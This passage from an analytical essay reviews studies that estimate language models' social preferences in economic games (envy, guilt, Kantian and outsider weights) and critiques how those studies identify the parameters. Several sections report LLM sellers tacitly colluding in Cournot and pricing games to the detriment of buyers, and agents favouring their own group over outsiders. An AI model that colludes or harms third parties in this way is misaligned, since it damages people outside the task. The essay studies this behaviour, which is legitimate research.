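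The utility function starts with the player's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for each point by which the player is behind (*envy*) or ahead (*guilt*). It also has a *Kantian weight*, the share of utility that depends on what the player would earn if the other player used the same strategy. The estimates for GPT-4o were 0.04 for envy, 0.61 for guilt and 0.05 for the Kantian weight, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 for people.

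When a player is ahead, the guilt parameter is the weight on the other player's payoff. Ignoring the small Kantian term, GPT-4o valued one point for its partner as much as about 1.6 points for itself (0.61/0.39). People valued a partner's point at about 0.3 of their own.

That number came from choices like the following one in a prisoner's dilemma. A second player whose partner has cooperated can cooperate too, for 45 points each, or defect, for 90 points against the partner's 10. With guilt of g, defecting is worth 90 − 80g, so the player cooperates only if g is above 45/80, or about 0.56. The table gives the corresponding threshold for each of the six dilemmas, calculated from the payoffs.

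| Each earns if both cooperate | Second player earns by defecting | Partner then earns | Guilt needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o runs that cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 55 | 90 | 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 65 | 90 | 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 65 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 75 | 90 | 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 75 | 80 | 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

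People cooperated more as the threshold fell. GPT-4o cooperated nearly every time, which implies a guilt above 0.56 but gives little evidence of how far above. The trust games do not narrow the range, because their highest threshold is 0.5. The estimate of 0.61 therefore depends heavily on a few defections and on the assumed form of the noise.

Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have followed a fixed rule, such as cooperating whenever possible. A harsher dilemma could test this. If mutual cooperation paid only 30 each and the other two payoffs stayed at 90 and 10, the threshold would be 0.75. An agent with a guilt parameter of 0.61 would then usually defect, while a rule-follower would still cooperate, even though cooperating cuts the pair's total from 100 to 60.

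Payoffs clearly changed GPT-4o's behaviour in one game, an ultimatum game in which it was the responder. It accepted 20 points out of 100 in 96% of runs but accepted 15 in only 54%. Rejecting gave each player 10. A player who is indifferent between 10 each and getting 15 while the other player gets 85 has an envy of 5/70, or about 0.07, so this game provides more information about GPT-4o's envy than the games in which it always accepted.

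The model's stated beliefs are another source of error. GPT-4o cooperated as first player in 97% of the dilemmas but expected only 53% of others to do so, whereas people's expectations roughly matched their own behaviour. The utility function uses the stated beliefs without correction, so if GPT-4o did not act on them when choosing, the mismatch distorts the fitted parameters.

For these reasons, Lu and colleagues describe their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour and do not claim to have recovered the model's true preferences. The estimates also describe only one model. Two small reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, though they did accept offers in the ultimatum game, as a selfish player would.

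### Envy and guilt in a smaller model

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimates envy and guilt for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The model played ultimatum games with 2 to 10 units to divide, 100 times for each configuration. The researchers calculated envy from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and guilt from its average offer. They report envy of about 0.45 and guilt of about 0.54. They note that the usual estimates for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt, so Gemma reverses the human order, in which envy is higher than guilt.

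Whether people show more envy than guilt depends on the experiment. Like GPT-4o and Gemma, Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects had more guilt (0.24) than envy (0.16). Charness and Rabin's participants put a substantial weight on the other person when ahead and almost none when behind, which amounts to guilt without envy. The two models differ from these people in the strength of their guilt.

Gemma's envy estimate is also hard to reconcile with its choices. Corazzini and colleagues say that it accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 leaves a player 8 units behind the other player, which is worthwhile only if 1 − 8 × envy is at least zero, so envy can be at most 0.125. Accepting 1 unit out of 4 allows envy of up to 0.5. The published estimate may combine loose limits from small sums with tight limits from large ones.

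Guilt is hard to estimate because different values can lead to the same offer. With this utility function, a proposer who does not fear rejection keeps everything if guilt is below 0.5 and offers half if it is above 0.5. An offer of half could therefore come from a proposer with a guilt of 0.54 or 0.9. It could also come from a proposer with no guilt who expects the other player to reject anything less. A dictator game rules out this last explanation, because the recipient cannot refuse.

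### Training a model towards a known preference

One way to test an estimator is to use it on an agent whose preferences are already known. Lu and colleagues came close to doing this by training GPT-4o to follow a utility function they had chosen. Describing the preference in the prompt had not worked, because GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt called it self-interested or moral.

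Two versions of GPT-4o were trained on 400 worked examples each, all of them prisoner's dilemmas, with a different utility function for each version. One version learned from examples with selfish players. In one of these, mutual cooperation gives each player 81, mutual defection gives each 38, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. The example assumes that 28% of second players cooperate after the first player cooperates, and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. The first player's expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. The training answer is to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. The other version learned from examples that gave equal weight to the player's own expected payoff and to the Kantian consideration of what would happen if both players did the same.

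The researchers then ran both versions through the original eighteen games and fitted the utility function again.

| | Envy | Guilt | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate after selfish training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Estimate after Kantian training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training moved most of the fitted parameters towards their targets, but the selfish version ended up with a guilt parameter close to a person's and a higher Kantian weight than before, possibly because it still made choices that lowered its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it stopped cooperating in response to cooperation, as intended, but it cooperated every time it moved first, even though defecting would have paid more according to its own stated beliefs. In the trust games, which were not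 part of its training, it returned money 55% of the time, although keeping everything always pays more. It also rejected every offer of 15 points in the ultimatum game, taking 10 instead.

The version trained to be selfish may therefore not have been selfish, as the estimates indicated. Because the training only partly worked, the experiment cannot distinguish estimation errors from training failures.

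Buchanan and Foster ran a cleaner test with risk aversion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the preference strength that a chosen utility function implies for each menu of investments, instead of on worked answers. On menus the model had not seen, they estimated risk-aversion coefficients of 0.000087 and 0.00456, against targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Both gaps are larger than the reported standard errors can explain, but small compared with the differences between models without this training.

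An experimenter could check a measure of outsider weight by training a copy of an open model towards an ω of 0.5 on some combinations of group gain and outsider harm, then fitting ω on new combinations to see whether it comes out near 0.5. However, Buchanan and Foster tested their model on the task it was trained on, and the selfish GPT-4o shows that a trained preference may not extend to a different game.

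### Choice probabilities without sampling

If a model drains the marsh in the farm game with probability 0.9, an experimenter who samples 20 answers will estimate that probability with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With an open model, the experimenter can calculate the probability exactly from the scores behind the answer after one run. Buchanan and Foster needed 1,360 runs for each open model's risk estimate, including the repeats with swapped labels. For each closed model, they sampled about 16,000 answers to a smaller set of menus.

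The same saving would apply to estimates of ω. Reading the scores also makes a wrong utility function easier to detect, because exact scores don't have the chance scatter that sampled answers do. Any scatter around the fitted model must then come from something it leaves out. One example is a fixed aversion to causing harm, which would appear as a sudden drop in the log-odds when harm rises from zero to a very small amount. In the investment task, Buchanan and Foster's utility function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' scores. Nobody knows whether a function with a single outsider weight would fit as well.

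Refusals could bias estimates more when the choices involve harm than when they involve investments. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to words other than the labels on the menu, and Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion from the labels alone. That is reasonable if the missing probability doesn't depend on the payoffs. But a model asked to ruin a fisher's catch may be more likely to refuse as the harm grows. An estimate from the remaining answers would then miss part of the model's response to harm and could understate ω. The experimenter should check whether the probability outside the menu rises with the level of harm.

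### Other prompts and other games

A fitted weight is only useful if it holds when the wording changes. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in dictator games, varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the amount to be split and its unit. To average out the effects of phrasing, they worded the request in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times.

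Most models usually gave away half, whereas people give about 28% on average. Short system prompts, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant, changed little. But two longer ones, taken from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots, made several models much more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini also gave away much more when the currency was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin" in the prompt. It became more generous as the amount grew, while people become less so.

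An estimate from such data describes a model under a particular prompt. Companies that deploy agents usually write long system prompts, so an experimenter should measure ω under the prompt the agent will have. Choices from the models that gave half every time are not necessarily more informative either, because the amount a model gave up for each unit the recipient received never varied.

The dollar value of the points seems to matter less. Lu and colleagues varied it from $0.50 to $5,000 per point without changing GPT-4o's behaviour, and Leng and Yuan found little effect when they varied the value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000. These results don't show that weights are constant at high stakes, because the models may have ignored money they would never receive.

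Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues estimated language models' inequality aversion and patience in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026). According to Lu and colleagues' summary of this work, the models' choices had a clear economic structure in simple allocation games, but depended on framing and became less stable in more complex tasks that unfolded over time.

A stricter test is to fit an agent on one game and have it predict choices in another. Manning and Horton (2026) did this in *General Social Agents* to predict people's choices, so their results do not describe the model's own preferences. They wrote prompts telling GPT-4o to reason a certain number of steps ahead, then used fewer than 200 human answers from one game to choose the mixture of prompts that fit best. To test the mixture on other games, they defined 883,320 new ones, drew 1,500 at random and recruited people to play them.

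On average, the fitted agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the prompts. They also beat standard game-theoretic predictions. They assigned 1.22 times as much probability to those choices as guessing uniformly at random would, so GPT-4o without the prompts did worse than random guessing.

Agents given prompts with no theory behind them, such as instructions to imitate historical figures, sometimes matched people's choices in one game but not in others. Manning and Horton give the example of a dictator game in which an agent told to give between $6 and $9 could perfectly reproduce people's gifts out of $20, but the instruction would make no sense if the agent had only $5. A fitted ω could fail in the same way if the agent had learned a habit suited to one set of payoffs. Testing ω on held-out payoffs from the same game might not reveal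 this, so the experimenter should also test it on a held-out game with a different structure.

### One counterpart, one weight

Even stable estimates cannot show whether an agent cares about outsiders, because these games have none. An agent that values every other party's payoff at 0.6 times its own (ω = 1) would make the same choices, in all eighteen games and in every dictator game, as an agent that values its partner's payoff at 0.6 times its own and everyone else's at nothing (ω = 0). Even a perfect estimator would return the same weight for both.

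The "social welfare" motive in Leng and Yuan's regression is also based on a total that includes only the two players. When the prompt said that the two belonged to the same group, the coefficient on this total rose by 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for Llama 3 70B. The weight these models give the other player can therefore depend on group membership, but because the regression ignores amounts, it does not measure how many points for a stranger are worth one point for a fellow group member.

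Lu and colleagues also ran a pricing game that does affect outsiders, though the fitted utility function has no term for them. Two copies of a model competed as sellers for 300 rounds, in three runs, under a prompt that stressed long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Over the last 20 rounds, the Kantian version charged an average of 1.64 and the selfish version 1.73. The original GPT-4o, which had the highest fitted guilt towards its partners, charged 1.84.

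A seller's guilt towards its rival does not protect buyers, because raising its price sends customers to the rival. Based on the game's demand function, the original GPT-4o's prices earned the two sellers together about 22 more per round than the competitive price would have, and left the buyers about 32 worse off. A seller that counted both sellers equally would accept that trade only if its ω were below about 0.68.

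The same model charged only 1.53 when the prompt encouraged undercutting, so its high prices may reflect the prompt's objective more than any preference of its own about buyers. No choice in the eighteen games could have shown what that preference was.

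## A market game whose fitted model leaves out the other side

The pricing game of Lu and colleagues harmed buyers, whom the fitted utility function left out, but nobody presented that function as a measure of concern for buyers. By contrast, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) fitted a weight to language models' choices in a market game and called the outcome at a weight of 1 the social optimum, although the sum used to define it included only the players.

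The two agents ran on Gemini, Google's language model, and played a Cournot game, a market model in which participants choose quantities and the total determines the price. An agent that chose a quantity x earned 15x − xX, where X is the sum of the two quantities. This can be read as each agent buying x units, which it values at 15 each, and paying X per unit, so buying more raises the price for both.

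If both agents choose 5, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing its quantity alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could earn 31.6 by raising its quantity to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75.

### A weight that rises and collapses

In the fitted model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus θ (theta) times its partner's. Setting the derivative with respect to its own quantity to zero gives

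θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

where x₁ is the agent's quantity and x₂ is its partner's. Both agents began at 5, where θ is 0. In round 2, the first agent cut its quantity to 4 while the second stayed at 5, so the first agent's θ was (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. The second agent then cut to 4 as well, for a θ of 0.75, and the first went down to 3.75. By round 5 both were at 3.75, and θ was 1 for each.

The fitted values match the formula if each agent was responding to its partner's previous quantity. The second agent's choice of 5 in round 2 counts as a θ of 0 because its partner had just played 5. If the second agent had foreseen its partner's cut to 4, the same choice would imply a θ of 0.25.

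Cooperation broke down at the end of the game. In round 9, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 against the other's 3.75, which lowered its θ to 0.6. In the final round, the other agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5, so its θ was 0. This looks more like self-interest than altruism that fades as the end approaches, as Yao, Chen and Zhang describe it, because the weight disappeared once the partner could no longer retaliate.

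Economists call this kind of weight the "coefficient of cooperation", which Cyert and DeGroot introduced in 1973. Escrihuela-Villar (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution*, proves that in a symmetric market, a model with this weight predicts the same quantities as one in which firms care only about their own profits but expect rivals to react to their choices. A selfish agent that expects its partner to match every cut in quantity, unit for unit, would therefore choose 3.75 and appear to have a θ of 1. In the last round, the same agent could not influence any later move, so it would return to the selfish reply, as the Gemini agent did.

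In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models acting as sellers also kept their quantities below the Nash level, in some cases at least doubling the price. Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion. The models limited their quantities when they played each other, but priced competitively against programmed opponents that always played the Nash quantity or the best reply to recent play. An agent that simply valued its rival's payoff would have limited its quantity against those opponents too.

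Yao, Chen and Zhang also tested what happens after a betrayal by forcing one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625. The other agent responded with 5, although 4.69 would have earned it more. The researchers explain this with a second parameter, γ, which penalises differences between the two quantities. They assume that θ had fallen to 0 and calculate a γ of 1. But one choice cannot determine two parameters. The same choice also fits a γ of 0 and a θ of −0.11, which would amount to a mild wish to hurt the partner.

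### The other side of the market

The price that the agents pay goes to sellers, whose surplus Yao, Chen and Zhang do not report. We can calculate it from the payoffs if we assume that the price line is the sellers' supply curve. When the agents buy X units in total, one more unit then costs the sellers X to supply. The sellers receive X² for goods that cost them X²/2, so their surplus is X²/2. The other side's surplus is the same if the agents are instead sellers with no costs who face a price of 15 − X. The agents' own payoffs do not change, and the buyers' surplus is X²/2.

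| Total quantity (X) | Two agents together | Other side | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (θ = 1) | 56.25 | 28.125 | 84.375 |
| 10 (θ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Moving from 10 to 7.5 gives the two agents a group gain of 6.25 and causes an outsider harm of 21.875, or 3.5 units of harm per unit of gain. A pair that counted both members equally would prefer 7.5 to 10 only if its outsider weight, ω, were below about 0.29. Agents maximising total welfare would instead move up to 15.

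Game theorists often use "social optimum" for the highest sum of the players' payoffs, which is harmless when nobody else is affected. But in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, which Yao, Chen and Zhang cite, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005) count both sides of the market. They measure the buyers' utility minus the suppliers' costs, and payments drop out because one side's payment is the other's income. By this measure, two selfish agents lose 11% of the surplus available in this game, and the supposed social optimum, at θ = 1, loses 25%. Johari and Tsitsiklis also prove that two identical selfish buyers never lose more than 20% when the supply curve is smooth and convex, so the outcome at θ = 1 is less efficient than selfish play could be under any such curve.

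The mislabelling matters less in the other game that Yao, Chen and Zhang used, in which agents bid for shares of a network. In the standard version, each agent's share is proportional to its bid. If two agents both cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each still gets half of the network, and together they save 0.8 that the operator would have received. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* measures efficiency by the users' total utility from the resource, which this change does not affect. The operator's loss equals the agents' gain, so a pair with an ω of 0.5 would cut its bids but would refuse to cut its total quantity from 10 to 7.5 in the Cournot game. Running the same agents in both games could therefore narrow down ω, if the agents knew about the other side.

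Some experiments do measure what happens to the other side. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers run by language models set prices for 200 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The sellers' joint profit was a poor guide to how consumers fared. Four GPT sellers together earned 0.255 per period, and consumer surplus was 0.29. Two GPT and two DeepSeek sellers together earned slightly more, 0.275, but consumer surplus was 0.96, compared with 1.02 at Nash prices. The four GPT sellers' prices had drifted above even the monopoly price, which hurt both sellers and consumers.

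Lee's figures also allow a rough calculation of harm per unit of gain, with both measured relative to Nash prices. Claude sellers gained 0.38 and consumers lost 0.52, a ratio of 1.4. Gemini sellers gained 0.35 and consumers lost 0.79, a ratio of about 2.3, because four of the twenty Gemini runs froze at a price of 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05. The two markets look similar on an index based only on profit, at 79% and 72% of the monopoly gain.

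### One quantity, two explanations

Leaving out the other side can also make a caring pair look selfish. Suppose the two agents act together and maximise their joint payoff plus ω times the other side's surplus:

15X − X² + ω·X²/2

The derivative is 15 − 2X + ωX. Setting it to zero gives X = 15/(2 − ω), which is 7.5 when ω is 0, 10 when ω is 0.5 and 15 when ω is 1.

The Nash outcome of X = 10 therefore fits two agents who each care only about themselves, and also a pair that cooperates fully and gives outsiders half the weight of members. The fitted θ is 0 in both cases, so the second pair would appear to have no concern for anyone.

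In between, the two kinds of concern offset each other. If each agent gives its partner a weight of θ and the other side a weight of s, both relative to its own payoff, then each chooses 15/(3 + θ − 2s). Fitting a model that leaves out the other side gives an estimate of only the combination θ − 2s. The outcome at 3.75 each is less ambiguous because θ − 2s must equal 1, so an agent that values its partner no more than itself cannot be giving the other side a positive weight.

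Weights near one half are realistic, at least for people. *What Do Shareholders Want?* (Ericson, 2024) reports a survey in which a roughly representative sample of Americans said how they would vote, as shareholders, between a pricing strategy that maximised profit and one that earned less but benefited consumers. The median respondent valued a dollar of consumer surplus as much as 44 cents of profit. Among people who owned stock, the median was 27 cents. Only 7% of the whole sample voted for pure profit maximisation. The votes were hypothetical, and shareholders have a selfish reason to want low prices if they also buy the product.

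Two agents that jointly carried out the median respondent's wishes in the Cournot game would choose a total quantity of about 9.6. The fitted model would give each of them a θ of 0.12, which would make them look almost entirely selfish.

### Which payoff changes would separate them

The utility function needs a separate term for the other side. *The Effect of Strategic Firm Objectives on Competition* (2015) includes one in its theoretical model of two firms, which treats concern for competitors' profits and concern for consumer surplus as distinct. The extra term helps only if the payoffs change in a way that affects the two concerns differently. The table shows the calculated total quantity that each kind of agent would choose after various changes.

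| Change to the game | Selfish agents | Agents acting together with ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Each unit is worth 18 instead of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| The price rises twice as fast | 5 | 5 |
| The experimenter makes up all of the other side's losses | 10 | 7.5 |
| The experimenter doubles the other side's surplus | 10 | 15 |
| One agent plays alone | 7.5 | 10 |
| A third agent joins | 11.25 | 10 |

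Changing the value of a unit or the slope of the price line does not identify how much the agents value the other side, because the agents' payoffs and the other side's surplus change in step. A farm game has the same problem when harm is always a fixed multiple of gain.

Economists who study real markets have a related problem, since high prices may reflect either weak competition or high costs. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) finds that how competitively firms behave cannot be identified from the data unless something rotates the demand curve, changing its slope as well as its height. Rotation would not be enough here, because the experimenter already knows the agents' costs and needs to estimate their concern for outsiders, whose losses change with the price when demand rotates.

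Changing only the other side's stake is the most direct test, because it leaves the agents' own payoffs unchanged and so gives selfish agents no reason to respond. The pair that cares about the other side restricts its quantity most when the experimenter compensates that side, since the restriction then harms nobody.

Having one agent play alone is also informative, and it removes the question of what the agent expects from a partner. Adding a third agent is less reliable. The prediction of 10 assumes that the third agent cooperates as smoothly as the first two, but three agents may find it harder to coordinate, which would also raise the total.

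### What the agents knew

None of these tests would work with the original prompts, which did not mention that anyone on the other side lost when the agents cut their quantities. A θ of 1 under those prompts leaves ω unmeasured and does not show that ω is 0.

The prompts may also have produced some of the cooperation. Some prompts recommended collaboration, so an agent that cut its quantity may have been following that advice. Yao, Chen and Zhang found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and presented the game as non-zero-sum. The term "non-zero-sum" is accurate for the two players, but it suggests that cooperating creates value, when the move from 10 to 7.5 reduces everyone's combined total by 15.6 points.

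The agents relied heavily on fairness in their written reasoning, but only on fairness between players. In games with more than two agents, they cooperated when they could see each other's quantities and behaved erratically when they saw only the total, which is all that matters to the other side.

An agent may still recognise a market's other side without being told. Lee's prompt did not mention coordination, yet Gemini sellers used a form of the word "collude" in 23% of their notes to themselves, and Claude sellers in 21%. These counts suggest that an agent may have some loss to buyers in mind, though they do not show whether the sellers were embracing or rejecting collusion, and the experimenter does not know how large that loss is.

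An experimenter could remove this uncertainty by stating all three payoffs in the same points, dropping any advice to collaborate, and running the game with and without the line about the other side. The case for an ω near 0 would be much stronger if agents that had shown they understood that line still settled at 3.75 each, and stayed there when the experimenter doubled the other side's stake.

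## Language models dividing points between their own group and another

The agents in the Cournot game never learned that anyone was on the other side of the market. A simpler task tells the agent what each recipient will get, so it knows that its choice affects outsiders. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. He then had them divide points between an anonymous person from their own group and one from the other. They tended to favour their own group, even though they kept no points themselves. Psychologists call this the *minimal-group* design, and several researchers have repeated it with language models.

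Here, "member" means the recipient from the agent's group, and "outsider" means the other recipient. The agent gets the same number of points whatever it chooses, so each choice trades the member's points against the outsider's.

### Three payoff tables

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Will LLM-powered Agents Bias Against Humans?*, ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a boarding-school student in one of two groups and divided points between a member of its own group and an outsider by choosing one of thirteen columns in a payoff table. In the three tables used, the outsider loses roughly two points, one point or half a point for each extra point the member gains. The table below gives the member's payoff, the outsider's payoff and, in brackets, their total.

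| Column | Double-penalty | Equal-penalty | Half-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, −21 (−9) | 18, 6 (24) | 19, −14 (5) |
| 2 | 10, −17 (−7) | 17, 7 (24) | 15, −12 (3) |
| 3 | 8, −13 (−5) | 16, 8 (24) | 11, −10 (1) |
| 4 | 6, −9 (−3) | 15, 9 (24) | 7, −8 (−1) |
| 5 | 4, −5 (−1) | 14, 10 (24) | 3, −6 (−3) |
| 6 | 2, −1 (1) | 13, 11 (24) | −1, −4 (−5) |
| 7 | 0, 0 (0) | 12, 12 (24) | −2, −2 (−4) |
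| 8 | −1, 2 (1) | 11, 13 (24) | −4, 1 (−3) |
| 9 | −5, 4 (−1) | 10, 14 (24) | −6, 3 (−3) |
| 10 | −9, 6 (−3) | 9, 15 (24) | −8, 7 (−1) |
| 11 | −13, 8 (−5) | 8, 16 (24) | −10, 11 (1) |
| 12 | −17, 10 (−7) | 7, 17 (24) | −12, 15 (3) |
| 13 | −21, 12 (−9) | 7, 18 (25) | −14, 19 (5) |

Agents also divided points between two members of their own group and between two outsiders, which shows how they choose when group loyalty cannot matter. In a separate condition, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The next table gives the average column chosen.

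| Payoffs | Member and outsider | Two members | Two outsiders | Member and human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the average fell well below the baselines, towards the columns that favour the member. When the outsiders were human, the average did not differ significantly from the baselines. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model favours its own group by default but has learned from human text to treat people well when it believes they are present.

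In the main text of their paper, low columns favour the member, but a sentence in the appendix gives the opposite order. The payoff tables and the agents' written explanations match the main text, so the appendix sentence is probably a slip. If it were correct, the same averages would mean that the agents favoured outsiders. The researchers also swapped the two rows of the equal-penalty table, and the agents then moved towards high columns, so they were not simply drawn to low numbers.

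### Which weights fit which columns

Suppose an agent values each column at the member's payoff plus ω times the outsider's. The payoffs then imply the following choices.

| ω | Double-penalty | Equal-penalty | Half-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.92 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.92 to 1 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| exactly 1 | 6 or 8 | 13 | 1 or 13 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| above 2 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

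The half-penalty table produced the lowest average, and Wang and colleagues describe the bias there as the largest. But this table gives the weakest evidence of a low ω. Compared with the equal split in column 7, column 1 gives the member 21 more points and the outsider 12 fewer, so the total rises by 9. An agent that maximises total welfare would therefore like column 1 and its mirror image, column 13, equally and prefer them to every other column. Even the slightest preference for its own group would make it choose column 1 every time.

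Choosing column 1 is much more informative in the double-penalty table. Compared with column 6, it gives the member 10 more points but takes 20 from the outsider, so it is worthwhile only if ω is below 0.5. A total-welfare maximiser picks column 6 or 8, for a total of 1. No agent that weights the outsider's points by ω picks the equal split, because column 6 or column 8 is better whatever the value of ω.

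In the equal-penalty table, every column adds up to 24 except the last, which adds up to 25 because it gives the member 7 points where the pattern implies 6. The 7 may be a misprint, but as printed, an agent that maximises total welfare should pick column 13 instead of being indifferent among all thirteen. Wang and colleagues state that each decision divides a fixed total, which is not true of the other two tables.

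None of the tables can distinguish an agent that ignores outsiders from one that wants them to do badly. Research with Tajfel's tables treats *maximum in-group profit* (the most points for the member) and *maximum difference* (the largest lead over the outsider) as separate strategies, but here column 1 achieves both. Psychologists usually use several pairs of tables, each a table and its reversal, and calculate a "pull score" for one strategy against another. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* describes one such set, in which one pair sets maximum difference against the strategies that give the most points to the member or to both recipients together. For example, an agent might choose whether to give the member 10 points and the outsider 12, or the member 8 and the outsider 4. Only an agent with an ω below −0.25 takes the second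 option.

### What an average column can hide

An average of 4.67 in the double-penalty table could come from very different groups of agents:

| Possible choices | Points gained by members, on average | Points lost by outsiders, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 39% choose column 1 and 61% choose column 7 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 27% choose column 1 and 73% choose column 6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 33% choose column 4 and 67% choose column 5 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

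In the top row, about two fifths of the agents have an ω below 0.5, and the others insist on equality. In the middle row, about a quarter have an ω below 0.5, and the rest have an ω between 0.5 and 1. In the bottom row, all the agents compromise between loyalty and fairness. Columns 4 and 5 are never the best choice for an agent with a fixed ω, unless ω is exactly 0.5, in which case the agent is indifferent among the first six columns.

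Wang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.34. If that is the error across 64 agents, the standard deviation between them was about 2.7. A mixture of columns 1 and 7 would give 2.9, a mixture of columns 1 and 6 would give 2.2, and agents clustered on columns 4 and 5 would give only 0.5, so the spread fits a mixture of extremes better than a cluster in the middle. The three printed explanations, all from one agent facing the half-penalty table, also fit a mixture of extremes. The agent chose column 7 for two members and for two outsiders, explaining that an equal allocation was fair. It chose column 1 for a member and an outsider, explaining that it wanted to support a classmate. It did not mention that column 7 takes 2 points from each recipient.

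Publishing how many agents chose each column would settle the matter and also show whether the changes between tables reflect ω at all. If every agent chose column 1 or 7, the share choosing column 1 was 39% in the double-penalty table, 47% in the equal-penalty table and 69% in the half-penalty table. But agents that only weigh payoffs would switch away from column 1 at almost the same weight in the last two tables, 0.92 and 1. More than a fifth of the agents would need weights in that narrow gap to explain the rise from 47% to 69%. It is more likely that many of them valued equal splits, which don't change the combined total in the equal-penalty table but lower it by 9 points in the half-penalty table.

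### Equal weights or equal splits

A taste for equal splits can be added to the utility function as a cost, e, for each point of difference between the two recipients:

member's payoff + ω × outsider's payoff − e × difference

In the equal-penalty table, moving one column away from the equal split in the member's favour gives the member 1 point, takes 1 from the outsider and widens the difference by 2. The agent's utility changes by

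1 − ω − 2e

The agent makes that move only if ω + 2e is below 1. Its choices between columns 1 and 7 depend on ω and e only through this sum, so we cannot use them to estimate ω and e separately. An agent that always chooses the equal split might have an ω of 1 and a mild taste for equality, or it might give outsiders no weight and have a strong taste for equality. The same problem arises whenever one recipient gains exactly as many points as the other loses.

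The other two tables do separate such agents, with a result that is easy to misread. Consider one agent with an ω of 0 and an e of 0.7, and another with an ω of 1 and an e of 0.1:

| | Double-penalty | Equal-penalty | Half-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0, e = 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ω = 1, e = 0.1 | 6 or 8 | 7 | 1 or 13 |

The agent that gives outsiders no weight appears perfectly fair because it chooses the equal split every time. In the half-penalty table, the agent that counts everyone equally chooses an extreme column, and it appears biased if that is column 1.

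This affects how to interpret the result about humans, an average of 6.95 in the half-penalty table. The agents may have chosen equal splits, giving up 9 points each time, or about half may have chosen column 1 and half column 13. Agents that maximised their coalition's payoff and had no preference for equality would produce neither pattern, so the result is somewhat encouraging. But if the agents chose equal splits, the result doesn't show that they gave humans the same weight as members.

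Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, used a design that separates these motives more clearly. In one choice, people divided points between a student in their own group and an outsider. They could give each student 4 points, give either one 6 and the other 4, or give the group member 7 and the outsider 2. Someone who values both students' points equally picks the 6 and 4, whoever gets the 6. Someone who ignores the outsider picks the 7 and 2, and someone who prefers equality picks the equal split.

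In two samples totalling 425 participants, people chose the equal split 71% to 75% of the time, the largest total 16% to 20% of the time, and their own group's advantage 8% or 9% of the time. They chose the largest total more often when it favoured the member (19% and 27%) than when it favoured the outsider (13% and 14%). Roets and colleagues then cut the equal split to 2 points each for two new samples. People still chose it about half of the time, even though another option gave one student 4 more points and the other 2 more. In the utility function above, e would have to exceed 2 to explain this. A flat rule in favour of equality seems more plausible than such a large penalty per point.

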